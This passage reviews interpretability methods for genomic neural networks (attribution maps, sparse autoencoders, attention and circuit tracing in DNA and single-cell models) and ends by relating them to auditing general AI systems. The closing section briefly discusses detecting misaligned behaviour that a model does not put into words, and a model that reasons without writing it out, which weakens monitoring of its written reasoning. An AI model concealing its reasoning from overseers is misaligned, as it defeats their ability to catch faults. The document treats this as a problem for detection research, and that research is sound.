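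A motif model with about 100 parameters chose correctly in 98% of pairs. Cheng and Zhang had built the correct positions into it, but a version that used only the distances between elements still reached 92%. The language models were not trained to recognise promoters, so the result concerns what their probabilities reflect. Fine-tuning might teach them the rule, or it might teach them to apply the shortcut to the new task.

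### Masked DNA and the choice of networks

CTCF showed the opposite pattern to SP1. Its maps located the motif well, but in the deletion test, masking the highest-scoring bases lowered the prediction no more than masking random ones. The test is probably at fault. When Han and Kim masked the whole sequence, the CTCF network still predicted binding with a probability of 0.60, compared with 0.03 for MAX. The CTCF curve also fell from 0.68 at the start to 0.56 with 32 bases masked, then rose to 0.77 with 128 masked. No cell contains a long run of Ns, and this network seems to have treated one as evidence of binding.

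Masking causes a different problem in DNABERT-2, which reads DNA in chunks of several letters. A 512-base sequence normally splits into about 112 chunks, but masking 50 bases raises that to about 186, so masking also changes how the unmasked DNA is split. HyenaDNA avoids this problem because it reads one letter at a time. A deletion curve therefore measures different things in the two networks.

One remedy is to replace bases with other bases, so that the altered sequences are still valid DNA sequences. *Utilizing Mutations to Evaluate Interpretability of Neural Networks on Genomic Data* (Ozbulak, Kang and colleagues, 2022) compared seven attribution methods using point mutations around the sites where cells start translating RNA into protein. If a network relies on composition, the replacements should preserve the frequencies of neighbouring pairs of bases, or the test will change the sequence's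 composition as well as the bases being tested.

The audit is also weaker evidence about BPNet and its relatives than its title might suggest. *DART-Eval* (2024), a benchmark on regulatory DNA, found no compelling advantage for DNA language models over simpler alternatives on most tasks. In the audit, the DNA language model DNABERT-2 classified only 58.7% of the MAX sequences correctly, and a map of a network that has learned so little is unlikely to show the motif.

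The type of output also matters. A network that predicts only yes or no can succeed by recognising the kind of region, such as a promoter. BPNet must also predict where in the region the reads fall, which can't be inferred from the region's overall composition. This is a reason to expect better maps from BPNet, but testing that expectation would require repeating the audit on BPNet-type networks, which have their own shortcuts, such as the Tn5 motif.

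### Planted motifs and networks with known weights

Researchers can avoid relying on incomplete databases by planting motifs in artificial DNA and checking whether a trained network's maps highlight them. A recent tool for this, *inMOTIFin* (Ferenc, Martini and colleagues, 2026), controls the position, spacing and co-occurrence of motifs and can also edit real sequences.

The planted positions are the ground truth about the data, but the network may have learned something else. If motifs A and B always occur together, a benchmark that treats A as the cause will penalize a faithful map of the network that computes 2*b*.

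Imperfect networks make the problem worse. In the realistic simulation by Prakash and colleagues, the networks reached AUCs of only 0.77 to 0.85, so they had probably missed some of the planted rules. Realism still matters, though. A method based on GradCAM, a technique from image recognition, did well in an earlier, simpler simulation but poorly in this one, where motifs also occurred in the negative sequences and their positions and combinations carried information.

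When an attribution map misses a planted motif, the attribution method may have failed or the network may not have learned the motif. Prakash and colleagues used the planted positions to judge the methods, so they had to assume that the networks had learned the motifs. Krismer, Hammelman and Gifford (2022), in *seqgra*, used planted positions mainly to judge whether networks had learned the rules, which required trusting the attribution scores.

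A network with near-perfect accuracy can still be hard to explain reliably. Tseng and colleagues show attribution maps for a network that was almost always right on simulated TAL and GATA motifs. Integrated gradients, a DeepLIFT variant and in silico mutagenesis gave noisy scores and sometimes disagreed about whether a real motif raised or lowered the prediction.

A network with known weights would show whether the explanation method or the network is at fault. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) built small networks by hand, each with one known behaviour, such as requiring two features together or letting one feature cancel another. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer, the attention-based design behind most language models. For DNA, someone could set a network's filters by hand so that it computes 2*b*. Any method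 that credited A would then be wrong about that network, whatever the data looked like.

Such networks are much tidier than trained ones, so a method that passes a test on them may still fail on a network that spreads a motif over twenty filters. Knowing the weights also doesn't determine what a score should mean, because mutagenesis and integrated gradients can give different scores for the same network and both be correct by their own definitions.

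A compromise is to train a network normally on data that force it to use a known feature. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) modified datasets this way in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* With DNA, a researcher could assign labels at random and then add a marker sequence to the positives only. Nothing else would predict the label, so any network that did better than chance on new sequences would have to use the marker.

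### Choosing a network by its maps

Retraining can change a map a great deal while barely changing accuracy. In Han and Kim's first three training runs for GATA1, the corrected motif scores were between 0.48 and 0.49, but two more runs gave 0.32 and 0.27 with almost no change in AUC.

To pick out the accurate networks with the most consistent maps, Majdandzic and colleagues use two measures. One takes the positions with the top 10% of scores in each sequence and counts the six-letter words there. If *p*(*w*) is the share of word *w* among these, and *q*(*w*) its share in the sequences as a whole, then

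consistency = Σ *p*(*w*) × log[*p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*)]

The sum runs over all words. If AGATAA makes up 10% of the high-scoring words but only 0.1% of all words, it contributes 0.1 × log(100), or about 0.46. If the high scores fall at random, *p* and *q* are similar and the total is near zero.

On synthetic data, networks with higher consistency generally had maps that highlighted the planted motifs more clearly. The team then applied the measures to 26 networks trained on ATAC-seq data. The most accurate networks were not the most consistent. The team also compared the maps of three networks with similar accuracy by eye, and the most consistent network's maps best resembled known motifs, which is evidence of plausibility.

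Like training with an attribution prior, selecting a network this way helps with biological inference but not with explaining a network already in use. Even for the biologist, consistency can help screen networks but doesn't show that what they learned is biological. A network that has learned an enzyme's preference will highlight it consistently, and one that correctly treats a motif differently in different surroundings may get a lower consistency score as a result.

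### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Many attribution methods have mathematical guarantees, such as the completeness of integrated gradients. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such guarantees don't ensure that a user can tell from the scores how a network behaves.

Two networks can give an input the same attribution score but respond differently to a small change in it. Suppose each network has one input, with a reference value of 0 and an actual value of 3. Network 1 computes *f*(*x*) = *x*. The output of network 2 rises from 0 to 5 at *x* = 2, then falls by 2 for each further unit. Both networks output 0 at the reference and 3 at the actual input, so any complete attribution method gives the input a score of 3 in both. But a small increase in the input from 3 raises the output of network 1 and lowers that of network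 2.

The main theorem makes this general. A user sees one feature's score and has to decide between two possible behaviours near the input, such as "rises" and "falls". For any rule the user adopts,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

where each term is the rule's worst success rate over all networks with one of the two behaviours. Tossing a coin already achieves 0.5 + 0.5. The theorem holds under these conditions:

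- The method is complete, and it is linear in the sense that a feature which doesn't interact with others gets the score it would get alone. SHAP, the common software for Shapley values, and integrated gradients both qualify.
- The network could be any member of a rich family, one that can combine any behaviour near the input with very different behaviour further away. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition and linear models don't.
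- The reference lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- Inputs are continuous, or discrete with more than a few possible values.

This is a worst-case result, so it might not apply to the networks that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test of whether a network's output rose with a feature or was sensitive to it. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

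A position in DNA has only four possible letters, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the effect of a single mutation. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly and then running the model many times. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of real sensitivities for ten continuous features, but a single DNA base needs only three runs for a complete answer, one for each alternative letter. This procedure is in silico mutagenesis. Testing every pair of changes in 1,000 bases takes far more runs, about 4.5 million.

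### Recommended controls and the case for current practice

Zhou and colleagues recommend controls in order of effort. The easiest are to use at least three methods of different types, compare the scores with random scores and with those for shuffled sequences, and report results for all test sequences instead of a few examples. Deletion and sufficiency tests come next, compared with random masking and run across different kinds of region. Han and Kim note that the audit by Zhou and colleagues lacks the recommended random comparison for its own motif scores. They would also add the prediction for a fully masked input and a check on whether the task can be solved using short words alone.

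Mutagenesis and integrated gradients should disagree when two motifs can replace each other, and that disagreement is informative. Zhou and colleagues tell researchers to stop if the methods strongly disagree, because the explanations are then probably unreliable, but this advice needs care when motifs may be interchangeable. A deletion test that masks both motifs together would show whether interchangeability explains the disagreement.

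Biologists can reasonably answer much of the criticism by saying that a hypothesis doesn't need a reliable source if someone is going to test it. When the BPNet team edited a Sox2 motif in living cells, Nanog binding fell nearby, and that result held regardless of how faithful the original map had been. Biologists also rarely act on one map, but pool thousands into a motif. Pooling averages out noise that would count as failure in an audit of single sequences, but it doesn't remove errors that all the maps share.

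Zhou and colleagues answer that experiments are expensive, and that researchers who test only their most convincing maps never learn how often the others are wrong. They suggest choosing sites at random across the whole range of scores and including known functional sites that the map ranks low. Researchers would register the list before the experiment and report every result, which would let them estimate how often the maps are right about the cell. The biologists' reply also applies only to claims that someone tests, and by the survey's count about one paper in 36 includes such a test.

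## Looking inside biological networks: features, attention and circuits

Attribution maps and virtual experiments describe how a network's predictions depend on its input. Mechanistic interpretability instead explains a network through its internal parts and how they interact. ARGMINN's first layer is readable by design, but most networks aren't built this way, so researchers have to look for readable parts after training.

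### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

At each position in the input, every layer of a network produces a list of numbers called activations, one per unit. A single unit may respond to several unrelated patterns. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own mixture of units. This works as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

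A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these mixtures. Let *x* be the activations of one layer at one position, and *μ* their average over the training data. A version called TopK computes

*h* = *W*enc(*x* − *μ*) + *b*

*f* = *h* with all but the *k* largest entries set to zero

*x̂* = *W*dec *f* + *μ*

Each entry of *f* is a feature, and the matching column of *W*dec is its direction, the mixture of units that the feature represents. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the reconstruction error, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖². The features outnumber the entries of *x*, often by four to one or more, but at most *k* features can be active at one position.

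Here is an invented example with two units, four features and *k* = 1. Suppose *x* − *μ* is (4, 3), and the encoder scores each feature by multiplying this by the feature's direction and adding up:

| Feature | Direction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 4 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 3 |
| 3 | (0.8, 0.6) | 5 |
| 4 | (0.6, −0.8) | 0 |

The autoencoder keeps only feature 3, and 5 × (0.8, 0.6) reproduces (4, 3) exactly, so this single feature describes the combined activity of both units.

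The autoencoder is trained only to rebuild the original network's activations from a few features. The training objective includes nothing about biology or about what the network does with those activations.

### Matching features to annotations

A new feature is just a number and a direction. To name it, researchers usually compare the places where it is active with a database of known biology. Guan, He and Zhang (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, give a simple example. They trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on the third layer of a small version of HyenaDNA, then compared the features with known binding sites on human chromosome 14. They measured the match in three ways:

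- Precision is the share of the feature's active bases that lie in annotated sites.
- Recall is the share of annotated bases where the feature is active.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a feature is active at 100 bases, 80 of them in GATA sites, and the GATA sites cover 200 bases in all. Its precision is 0.8, its recall 0.4 and its F1 about 0.53. If no other annotation fits better, the feature gets the label "GATA".

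Guan and colleagues found features that matched transcription-factor motifs with fairly high precision but variable recall. They also found a feature that is active wherever the DNA has a C. The activations can be expected to contain that letter because it is in the input, and the same is true, to a lesser degree, of a short motif.

### Present, used, or playing a role

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate claims that interpretability papers often run together. For a feature labelled "GATA" in a network that predicts accessibility, they would be:

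| Claim about the network | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Its activations contain information about GATA sites | The feature is active at those sites and rarely elsewhere |
| It uses that information | Removing the feature changes the prediction |
| The feature plays a stated role, such as raising accessibility only beside a partner motif | Interventions have the effects this role predicts and rival roles don't |

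A network can encode information that is of no use to it. Hu and colleagues cite studies of human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised it. Language models can also encode grammatical properties that their task doesn't require.

Removing a feature shows whether the output depends on it, but not what the feature does. If predicted accessibility falls, the feature might represent a GATA site, DNA rich in A and T, or something that lets a neighbouring motif take effect. The size of the effect can also mislead, because later parts of a network sometimes compensate for a disabled part, and by different amounts for different inputs.

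Hu and colleagues also point out that an autoencoder's features are only one way to break down the activations. Autoencoders trained separately on the same network can produce different features, even when each set covers much the same space.

Matching a feature to genome annotations gives evidence of what the feature corresponds to in biology, so it can support the claim that the network contains that information. It can't show what the network does with the feature, because the comparison doesn't include the network's output.

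### Evo 2 and the prophage feature

The best-known case is Evo 2, which predicts the next base of DNA. Goodfire, an interpretability company that worked with Evo 2's developers, described its method in a February 2025 post, *Interpreting Evo 2*. The team trained autoencoders on several layers and concentrated on layer 26 of the 32 in the smaller version of Evo 2. The training DNA came equally from eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants) and prokaryotes, such as bacteria. The autoencoder was a variant of TopK that limits the number of active features across a whole batch of positions, so it can use more features at some positions than at others.

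Some features matched protein-coding sequence or the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes. Others matched DNA that encodes particular protein shapes, such as the α-helix. In one region of the *E. coli* genome, these features lined up with the protein structure that AlphaFold 3 predicts.

Goodfire presents the features as "meaningful units of model computation", but its large-scale evidence for them is a version of the F1 score, which measures how well they match annotations of known biology, not how the network computes. The team also chose layer 26 because its features looked the most biologically interesting on a first inspection, which favoured plausible features from the start. Steering Evo 2's output by changing a feature would be direct evidence that the network uses that feature. Goodfire reports early signs that this works but calls the research preliminary.

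One feature, numbered f/19746, is active in prophages, the genomes of viruses that have inserted themselves into bacterial DNA. Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, tested it independently on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. They scored each method with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

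*TP* and *TN* are the numbers of correct positive and negative predictions, and *FP* and *FN* are the numbers of false positives and false negatives. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0. The measure suits this task better than accuracy because most of a bacterial genome is not prophage, so a detector that predicted no prophage anywhere would still have high accuracy.

| Method | Average MCC |
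|---|---|
| geNomad, an established tool | about 0.79 |
| Classifier trained on Evo 2's activations | 0.680 |
| ProkBERT-mini, a much smaller DNA model | 0.658 |
| Evo 2's feature f/19746 | 0.636 |

A single feature, which the autoencoder found without any examples of prophages, did nearly as well as a classifier trained to find them, which is good evidence that layer 26 contains the information in a compact form. However, the feature picked out prophages cleanly only in some genomes, and in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. The reference list is also incomplete. The models in the benchmark flagged 305 regions outside it. On manual review, 22 of these looked likely to be viral, and many others were weak or ambiguous cases.

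The benchmark also shows that a network's activations can contain information the network never learned. Lindsey and colleagues trained classifiers to tell viral from bacterial fragments using the activations of several DNA models. The MCC was 0.951 with the trained Nucleotide Transformer and still 0.583 when its weights were random.

Neither the feature's score nor the classifier's says whether Evo 2 uses the information to predict DNA. To find out, someone could remove f/19746 while Evo 2 runs, and check whether its next-base predictions get worse inside prophages but not elsewhere. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) applies a test of this kind to DNABERT-2, which learned to fill in hidden pieces of DNA. The researchers hid 15% of the pieces in 256 windows of human DNA, 4,453 in all, disabled chosen rows of weights and measured how much the network's error on the hidden pieces changed.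 They had picked out one of the rows for its extreme activity on a piece of the gene *ACTB*, and they tested it on separately sampled DNA. For pairs of rows they computed

interaction = (change in error without both) − (change without the first) − (change without the second)

A positive result means that removing both rows does more damage than expected from removing each one separately, as happens when each row can substitute for the other. The scores depend on the network's own task, so they are evidence about whether the network uses a part, regardless of that part's biological label.

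### Borzoi, AlphaGenome and other DNA models

Very little published work has examined a supervised sequence-to-function model in this way. The one clear example is *Learning monosemantic features in multitask DNA regulatory sequence models*, which trained TopK autoencoders on the early convolutional layers of Borzoi. It found features for the motifs of transcription factors and RNA-binding proteins, and for sequences that copy themselves around the genome. It labelled the features by searching motif databases, so the evidence again concerns what the features correspond to.

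Even so, the result partly answers the earlier objection to interpreting filters, because an autoencoder can apparently recover a motif that is spread across several of them. But early layers process only short stretches of DNA, where motifs are the expected finding. Explaining how Borzoi combines motifs into a prediction would require studying its later layers.

No comparable study of AlphaGenome seems to have appeared by December 2026, although its weights are available. Avsec and colleagues describe two sets of activations in the network, one for positions along the DNA and one for pairs of 2,048-base segments. The second set captures contacts between distant parts of a chromosome, so an autoencoder trained on it might show whether the network represents particular links between enhancers and promoters.

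Testing whether a feature matters would also be easier in these models than in a language model, because their outputs are separate, named measurements. If a Borzoi feature detects GATA sites, removing it should lower predicted accessibility at those sites in blood cells and leave the liver tracks mostly unchanged.

Some work on genomic language models goes beyond labels. In 2026, Ali trained autoencoders on Nucleotide Transformer and DNABERT-2 and recovered thousands of features that match motifs. He argues that the field has no principled way to tell a real concept from an artefact of sequence composition, so his framework adds interventions on the features. The worry is reasonable, since a feature that responds to GC-rich DNA will overlap with the many GC-rich motifs.

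### Attention as a map of gene regulation

Most of the detailed tests were done on single-cell foundation models such as Geneformer and scGPT, which don't read DNA. Their input is a list of the genes active in one cell. Geneformer's list ranks the genes by activity, while scGPT's includes their expression values. The models learn by predicting parts of these lists, using data from tens of millions of cells.

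Both are transformers, so they compute an attention weight for every pair of genes. Researchers have read a high weight between a regulator and another gene as a sign that the regulator controls that gene. Kendiukhov (2026) tested this reading in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, using data from CRISPRi, a technique that turns down one chosen gene in living cells. If attention maps regulation, turning down a regulator should change the expression of the genes with which it has the highest weights.

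| Score used to predict which genes respond | AUC |
|---|---|
| Correlation between the two genes' expression | 0.703 |
| Geneformer's attention in layer 13 | 0.704 |
| How much the responding gene's expression varies between cells | 0.881 |
| Variance, average expression and how often the gene goes undetected, combined | 0.895 |

These results are for K562, a leukaemia cell line. The third row uses 151 of the CRISPRi experiments and the other rows use 280, but the gap in results is far too large for that difference to explain.

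Variance is a property of a single gene, so it ranks genes the same way whichever regulator the experimenter turns down. It predicts well because genes that vary a lot tend to change in response to almost anything. It contains no information about which gene regulates which, yet it predicts much better than attention. Attention's AUC of 0.704 is therefore not good evidence that it captured regulatory relationships. Adding attention to the combined model changed its AUC by −0.0004. In a second cell line, attention predicted clearly better than correlation (AUC 0.747 against 0.658), but adding it to the combined model raised the AUC by only 0.0001.

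This is strong evidence against using attention to predict which genes a regulator affects. It is weaker evidence against using it to identify direct targets, because turning down one gene also changes others indirectly. The attention does contain some biological information, since its agreement with TRRUST, a database of regulators and their targets, rises in the later layers and reaches an AUC of 0.75 in layer 15.

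Kendiukhov then tested whether Geneformer uses the attention that appears to reflect gene regulation. Each of the model's 18 layers has 18 attention heads, which compute separate sets of attention weights. He ranked all 324 heads by agreement with TRRUST, disabled some and measured the AUC again.

| Heads disabled | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| 5 best matches to TRRUST | 0.704 |
| 20 best matches | 0.703 |
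| 50 best matches | 0.701 |
| 20 at random | 0.697 |

Only the drop for the 20 random heads was statistically significant. He concludes that the heads best aligned with known regulation are less important than random ones.

That conclusion goes further than the test supports. According to the paper's supplement, the score in these experiments was computed from attention weights, so it measures how well the remaining attention predicts CRISPRi results, not how well Geneformer performs its own task. Interfering with the TRRUST-ranked heads changed Geneformer's own output 23 times as much as interfering with the same number of random heads, which reverses the ranking. Disabling 50 random heads also caused no significant drop, which is odd if random heads matter more.

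The order of the layers may explain part of the pattern. The starting value of 0.704 is the AUC for layer 13, which suggests that the score was computed from that layer. If so, disabling anything in a later layer could not have changed it. Kendiukhov found a difference of exactly zero after disabling all the heads in layer 14, and again after disabling the non-attention part of layer 15, whereas disabling the non-attention part of layer 8 lowered the score. Heads that match TRRUST tend to be in late layers, while random heads are spread throughout the model. This score therefore does not depend on the best-aligned heads, but whether Geneformer can function without them remains open.

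### Feature atlases of Geneformer and scGPT

Attention weights are only one part of a transformer. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained a TopK autoencoder with *k* = 32 on the activations of every layer in both models.

| | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 18 | 12 |
| Activations per position | 1,152 | 512 |
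| Features per layer | 4,608 | 2,048 |
| Features that were ever active | 82,525 | 24,527 |
| Features with a biological label | 43,241 (52%) | 7,595 (31%) |
| Variation in the activations that the features reproduce | 77–85% | 86–94% |

The labels come from genes rather than positions in the DNA. For each feature, he took the 20 genes that activate it most and tested whether any pathway or other gene set was over-represented among them. If 100 of 2,000 genes belong to a pathway, 20 genes picked at random would include one of them on average, so a feature with eight is labeled with that pathway. One Geneformer feature responds most to *CDK1*, *CDC20* and other genes active in dividing cells, and is labeled "cell cycle".

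Some of the headline figures reflect the autoencoder more than Geneformer. Kendiukhov reports a more than 70-fold compression by treating each of the 82,525 features as a biological concept and dividing by Geneformer's 1,152 dimensions. But the features are counted across all 18 layers, and 1,152 is the size of a single layer. Within a layer the ratio is about four, which he chose when he set the dictionary size. Nearly half the features also have no label, so calling all of them biological concepts is premature.

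The study also tested whether the models use the labelled features. It removed 50 well-labelled features from layer 11 of Geneformer, one at a time, and compared the change in output at genes that fit the label with the change at all other genes. The median ratio was 2.36, and for six features it was above 10. In scGPT the median was 0.98, so the effect was no greater at the labelled genes than at the others. The scGPT test was compromised, however, because the first step of the analysis had not kept the original expression values and every gene had to be given a value of 1.

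The Geneformer result shows that the output depends on these features, but it is weaker evidence that their labels are right. A feature gets its label from the genes where it is most active, and removing it directly changes the activations only where it is active, so some of the larger effect at those genes would be expected even if the label were wrong. A fairer test would compare these genes with others that activate the feature just as strongly but don't fit the label.

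The atlas did poorly on gene regulation. Kendiukhov gave Geneformer cells in which CRISPRi had turned down one of 100 genes, 48 of them regulators listed in TRRUST. At least one feature changed in 92 of the 100 cases. But the changed features matched the regulator's known targets for only 3 of the 48 regulators (6%), and he had set 30% as the threshold for success. He then trained new autoencoders on a mixture of tissues, in case K562 cells were too uniform. Features from the best layer matched known targets for 5 of the 48, and he concludes that the limit is in Geneformer, not the autoencoder.

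The second attempt makes even these few successes doubtful. Five regulators, including GATA1, matched for the first time, but none of the original three matched again, as one would expect if most of the matches were luck.

Low statistical power could also explain some of the failures. Each experiment used 20 perturbed cells and changed only about 2.5 features on average, and TRRUST lists just a fraction of real targets. The result is decent evidence that these features are a poor guide to regulation, but it doesn't prove that Geneformer contains no information about regulation. The test also doesn't show how Geneformer uses the features. A network can depend heavily on a "cell cycle" feature to predict which genes are active together, even if the feature can't be used to identify which regulator controls them.

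### Tracing circuits between features

A circuit is a set of parts in a network that act on each other to produce some behaviour. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models*, looked for circuits among the features of the same two models. He ran each cell through the network normally, removed one source feature, ran the later layers again and recorded the change in every later feature. For each pair of features he computed

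*d* = (average change over 200 cells) / (standard deviation of the change)

A pair counts as connected if *d* is above 0.5 or below −0.5 and the change is in the same direction in more than 70% of cells. For example, if a later feature falls by 0.6 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, *d* is −1.2, and the pair is connected as long as the feature falls in more than 70% of cells. Across four combinations of model, cells and autoencoder, this criterion gave 96,892 connections.

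Between 65% and 89% of the connections were negative. Kendiukhov calls these inhibitory, which will confuse biologists, because a negative value means that the later feature falls when the source feature is removed, so the source was supporting it. Some of these connections may not involve any meaningful computation. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running total, so removing a feature early also removes it from what every later layer receives. A later feature with a partly similar direction could therefore fall even if no layer in between had used the source.

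To see whether the connections make biological sense, he counted how often the two features share a label. For Geneformer in K562 cells:

| How he chose the source features | Connections with a shared label |
|---|---|
| For rich annotation | 52.4% |
| At random from the labelled features, in two draws | 21.5% and 26.3% |
| Expected if labels were shuffled | 8.5% |

Choosing well-labelled features more than doubled the apparent coherence. Without this comparison, which few interpretability papers report, the 52.4% would have looked like a property of the network.

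This is also where feature labels are most easily mistaken for evidence of what the model computes. In one of the paper's examples, a feature labelled "DNA damage response" connects to later features for DNA unwinding and for two transitions in the cell cycle. The paper says that this mirrors the pathway by which a damaged cell stops dividing. The intervention shows that the later features depend on the earlier one, but the rest of the interpretation comes from the names. In a cell, DNA damage holds back the cell cycle, yet removing the damage feature in Geneformer weakens the cell-cycle features rather than strengthening them. The circuit and the pathway seem to share only a topic. Supporting a claim about the damage feature's role would require a prediction that holds for that feature but not for a general "dividing cell" feature.

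Kendiukhov explicitly separates causes inside the model from causes in the cell, and he tests the second kind with CRISPRi. Each circuit connection predicts whether one gene's expression should rise or fall when another is turned down. Guessing gets more than half of these right, because most predictions and most measured changes are negative:

chance = *P*(predicted fall) × *P*(measured fall) + *P*(predicted rise) × *P*(measured rise)

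With 85% of predictions and 55% of measurements negative, chance is 0.85 × 0.55 + 0.15 × 0.45, or 53.5%.

| Cells and gene pairs | Number of pairs | Correct direction | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| K562, all pairs | 785,087 | 52.08% | 52.06% |
| RPE1, all pairs | 816,410 | 56.40% | 56.05% |
| K562, pairs with ChIP-seq evidence of binding | 3,545 | 56.05% | 55.16% |
| RPE1, pairs with ChIP-seq evidence of binding | 5,009 | 60.27% | 59.24% |

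Without the correction for chance, 56% might have looked like modest success. Kendiukhov sees a weak but detectable signal in the pairs with binding evidence. But with so few pairs, the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points for K562 and 0.7 for RPE1, a line of non-cancerous retinal cells. Neither advantage is therefore clearly more than noise. Stronger support comes from the K562 circuits, whose regulator–target pairs were about twice as likely as expected to have ChIP-seq evidence of binding.

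The circuits are highly reproducible. When the tracing was repeated with 50, 100 or 200 cells, the strengths of the connections that appeared each time correlated at 0.97 or higher. Geneformer and scGPT also connected 1,142 of the same pairs of biological topics, about ten times the number expected by chance. The tracing therefore measures something stable about the networks, but so far it has barely helped predict what happens in a cell.

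### Labelled features as hypotheses

A biologist could fairly say that most of these objections matter only to people who study networks. Someone looking for prophages needs a signal that picks them out, whether or not Evo 2 uses that signal to predict the next base. Hu and colleagues similarly treat whatever researchers find inside a model as first a source of hypotheses about the world, to be tested with evidence from outside the model.

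The best example so far is the discovery of contamination in reference databases. *Decode-gLM* trained autoencoders on Nucleotide Transformer and found a feature for a cytomegalovirus enhancer, although the model's developers had excluded viral genomes from its training. It traced the signal to the contamination. The finding holds regardless of how the network uses the feature, and it is useful to both auditors and biologists. *Genome-Factory* (2025), a software library that links features to biological measurements, appropriately describes its labels as an initial step, not a validated tool for discovery.

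The defence works only if the hypotheses are better than those from sources that take less work. The prophage feature detects prophages reasonably well, but geNomad detects them better. Gene variance identifies responding genes better than attention does. The circuits yield 975,369 predictions about pairs of genes, and 98.7% of these pairs have no documented relationship. No laboratory can test that many, and the CRISPRi results give little reason to test these pairs before others.

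Labels also reflect what biologists already know, because a feature gets one by matching a database. The features most likely to represent something new are therefore the unlabelled ones, which make up between 41% and 55% of the features in each layer of Geneformer. Kendiukhov found that at least 95% of these belong to groups that also contain labelled features, but he cautions that this means little, since each layer has only 6 to 12 groups and they include nearly all the features. For a DNA model, a better test would be to find the sequences where an unlabelled feature is most active, mutate them in cells and measure what changes, with sequences where the feature is inactive as a control.

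## What research on general AI systems can take from genomics

A biologist who finds an unlabelled feature in a DNA network can set it aside and study one that matches a known protein. Someone checking a language model for hidden faults has to investigate unlabelled features too, because one of them may be the fault. They need to explain the model itself, including any rules it follows that are false about the world.

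This need has changed what the interpretability team works on at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words, and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading its written reasoning may catch less. Investigators often want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which part of the context drove its decision, and no laboratory assay can answer either question.

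Genomics is still useful to researchers who study general AI systems, mainly because genomics researchers have had many chances to mistake a fact about biology for a fact about a network.

### Stating which goal a result serves

A claim about a motif can concern the network or the cell, and a careful paper states which. A similar distinction applies to language models, even though they have no cell, because feature labels describe things outside the model. If a feature is active on text about lying, the label "lying" describes the text, much as "GATA" describes a stretch of DNA. An auditor wants to know whether the feature plays any part when the model itself lies, and a feature that responds to liars in novels might be inactive then.

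Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose automated description leaves out its effect on the output. (In a language model, a neuron is one hidden unit in the blocks that alternate with attention layers.) The neuron pushes the output towards the word "John" in two unrelated settings, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The description covers what activates the neuron and doesn't mention John. The neuron's inputs look like a mix of unrelated topics, even though its effect on the output is the same in both settings.

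### Comparing with simple baselines

Kendiukhov found that gene variance predicts experimental results better than Geneformer's attention does. Research on general AI systems can easily copy this kind of comparison with a simpler method. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) make a similar comparison for language models. They picked out neurons to detect harmful text, without training anything new. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a trained classifier is probably the better choice for a company that only wants a filter.

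However, a baseline can't refute an explanation of a model. Even if a list of keywords detects harmful text as well as a neuron does, the model may still rely on the neuron. The gene variance baseline was decisive because the competing claim was about cells rather than the model. Testing a claim about the model's computation requires a comparison that involves the model, such as whether disabling the neuron changes the output more than disabling a random neuron that is equally active. An auditor would also want to know whether the tool finds more faults than she would by reading the model's answers.

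The choice of negative examples matters for text as it does for DNA. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of neurons in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and gave them to a second model. Using a neuron's description, the second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, because the description "ships" would pass even for a neuron that responds only to the Titanic. Passages about other ships would be a harder test. Similarly, a network can separate SP1 binding sites from other DNA without using SP1's motif.

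Tigges and colleagues also ran a test that involves the model's output. They disabled a neuron and replaced its activity with values simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired, at least where the neuron was strongly active. This result is better evidence of faithfulness than the 95%.

### Randomised contexts and rare faults

Global importance analysis inserts a motif into many random sequences and averages the change in the prediction. Researchers could adapt this to text by adding a phrase to a thousand unrelated prompts, or switching on a feature while the model reads them, and recording how the output changes. This would separate the effect of the phrase from that of the words that usually accompany it.

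The backgrounds need more care than in genomics, where a shuffled sequence is still DNA. No user would write a shuffled paragraph, and the model may respond to how unusual it is. Real prompts drawn at random from many sources are a better choice.

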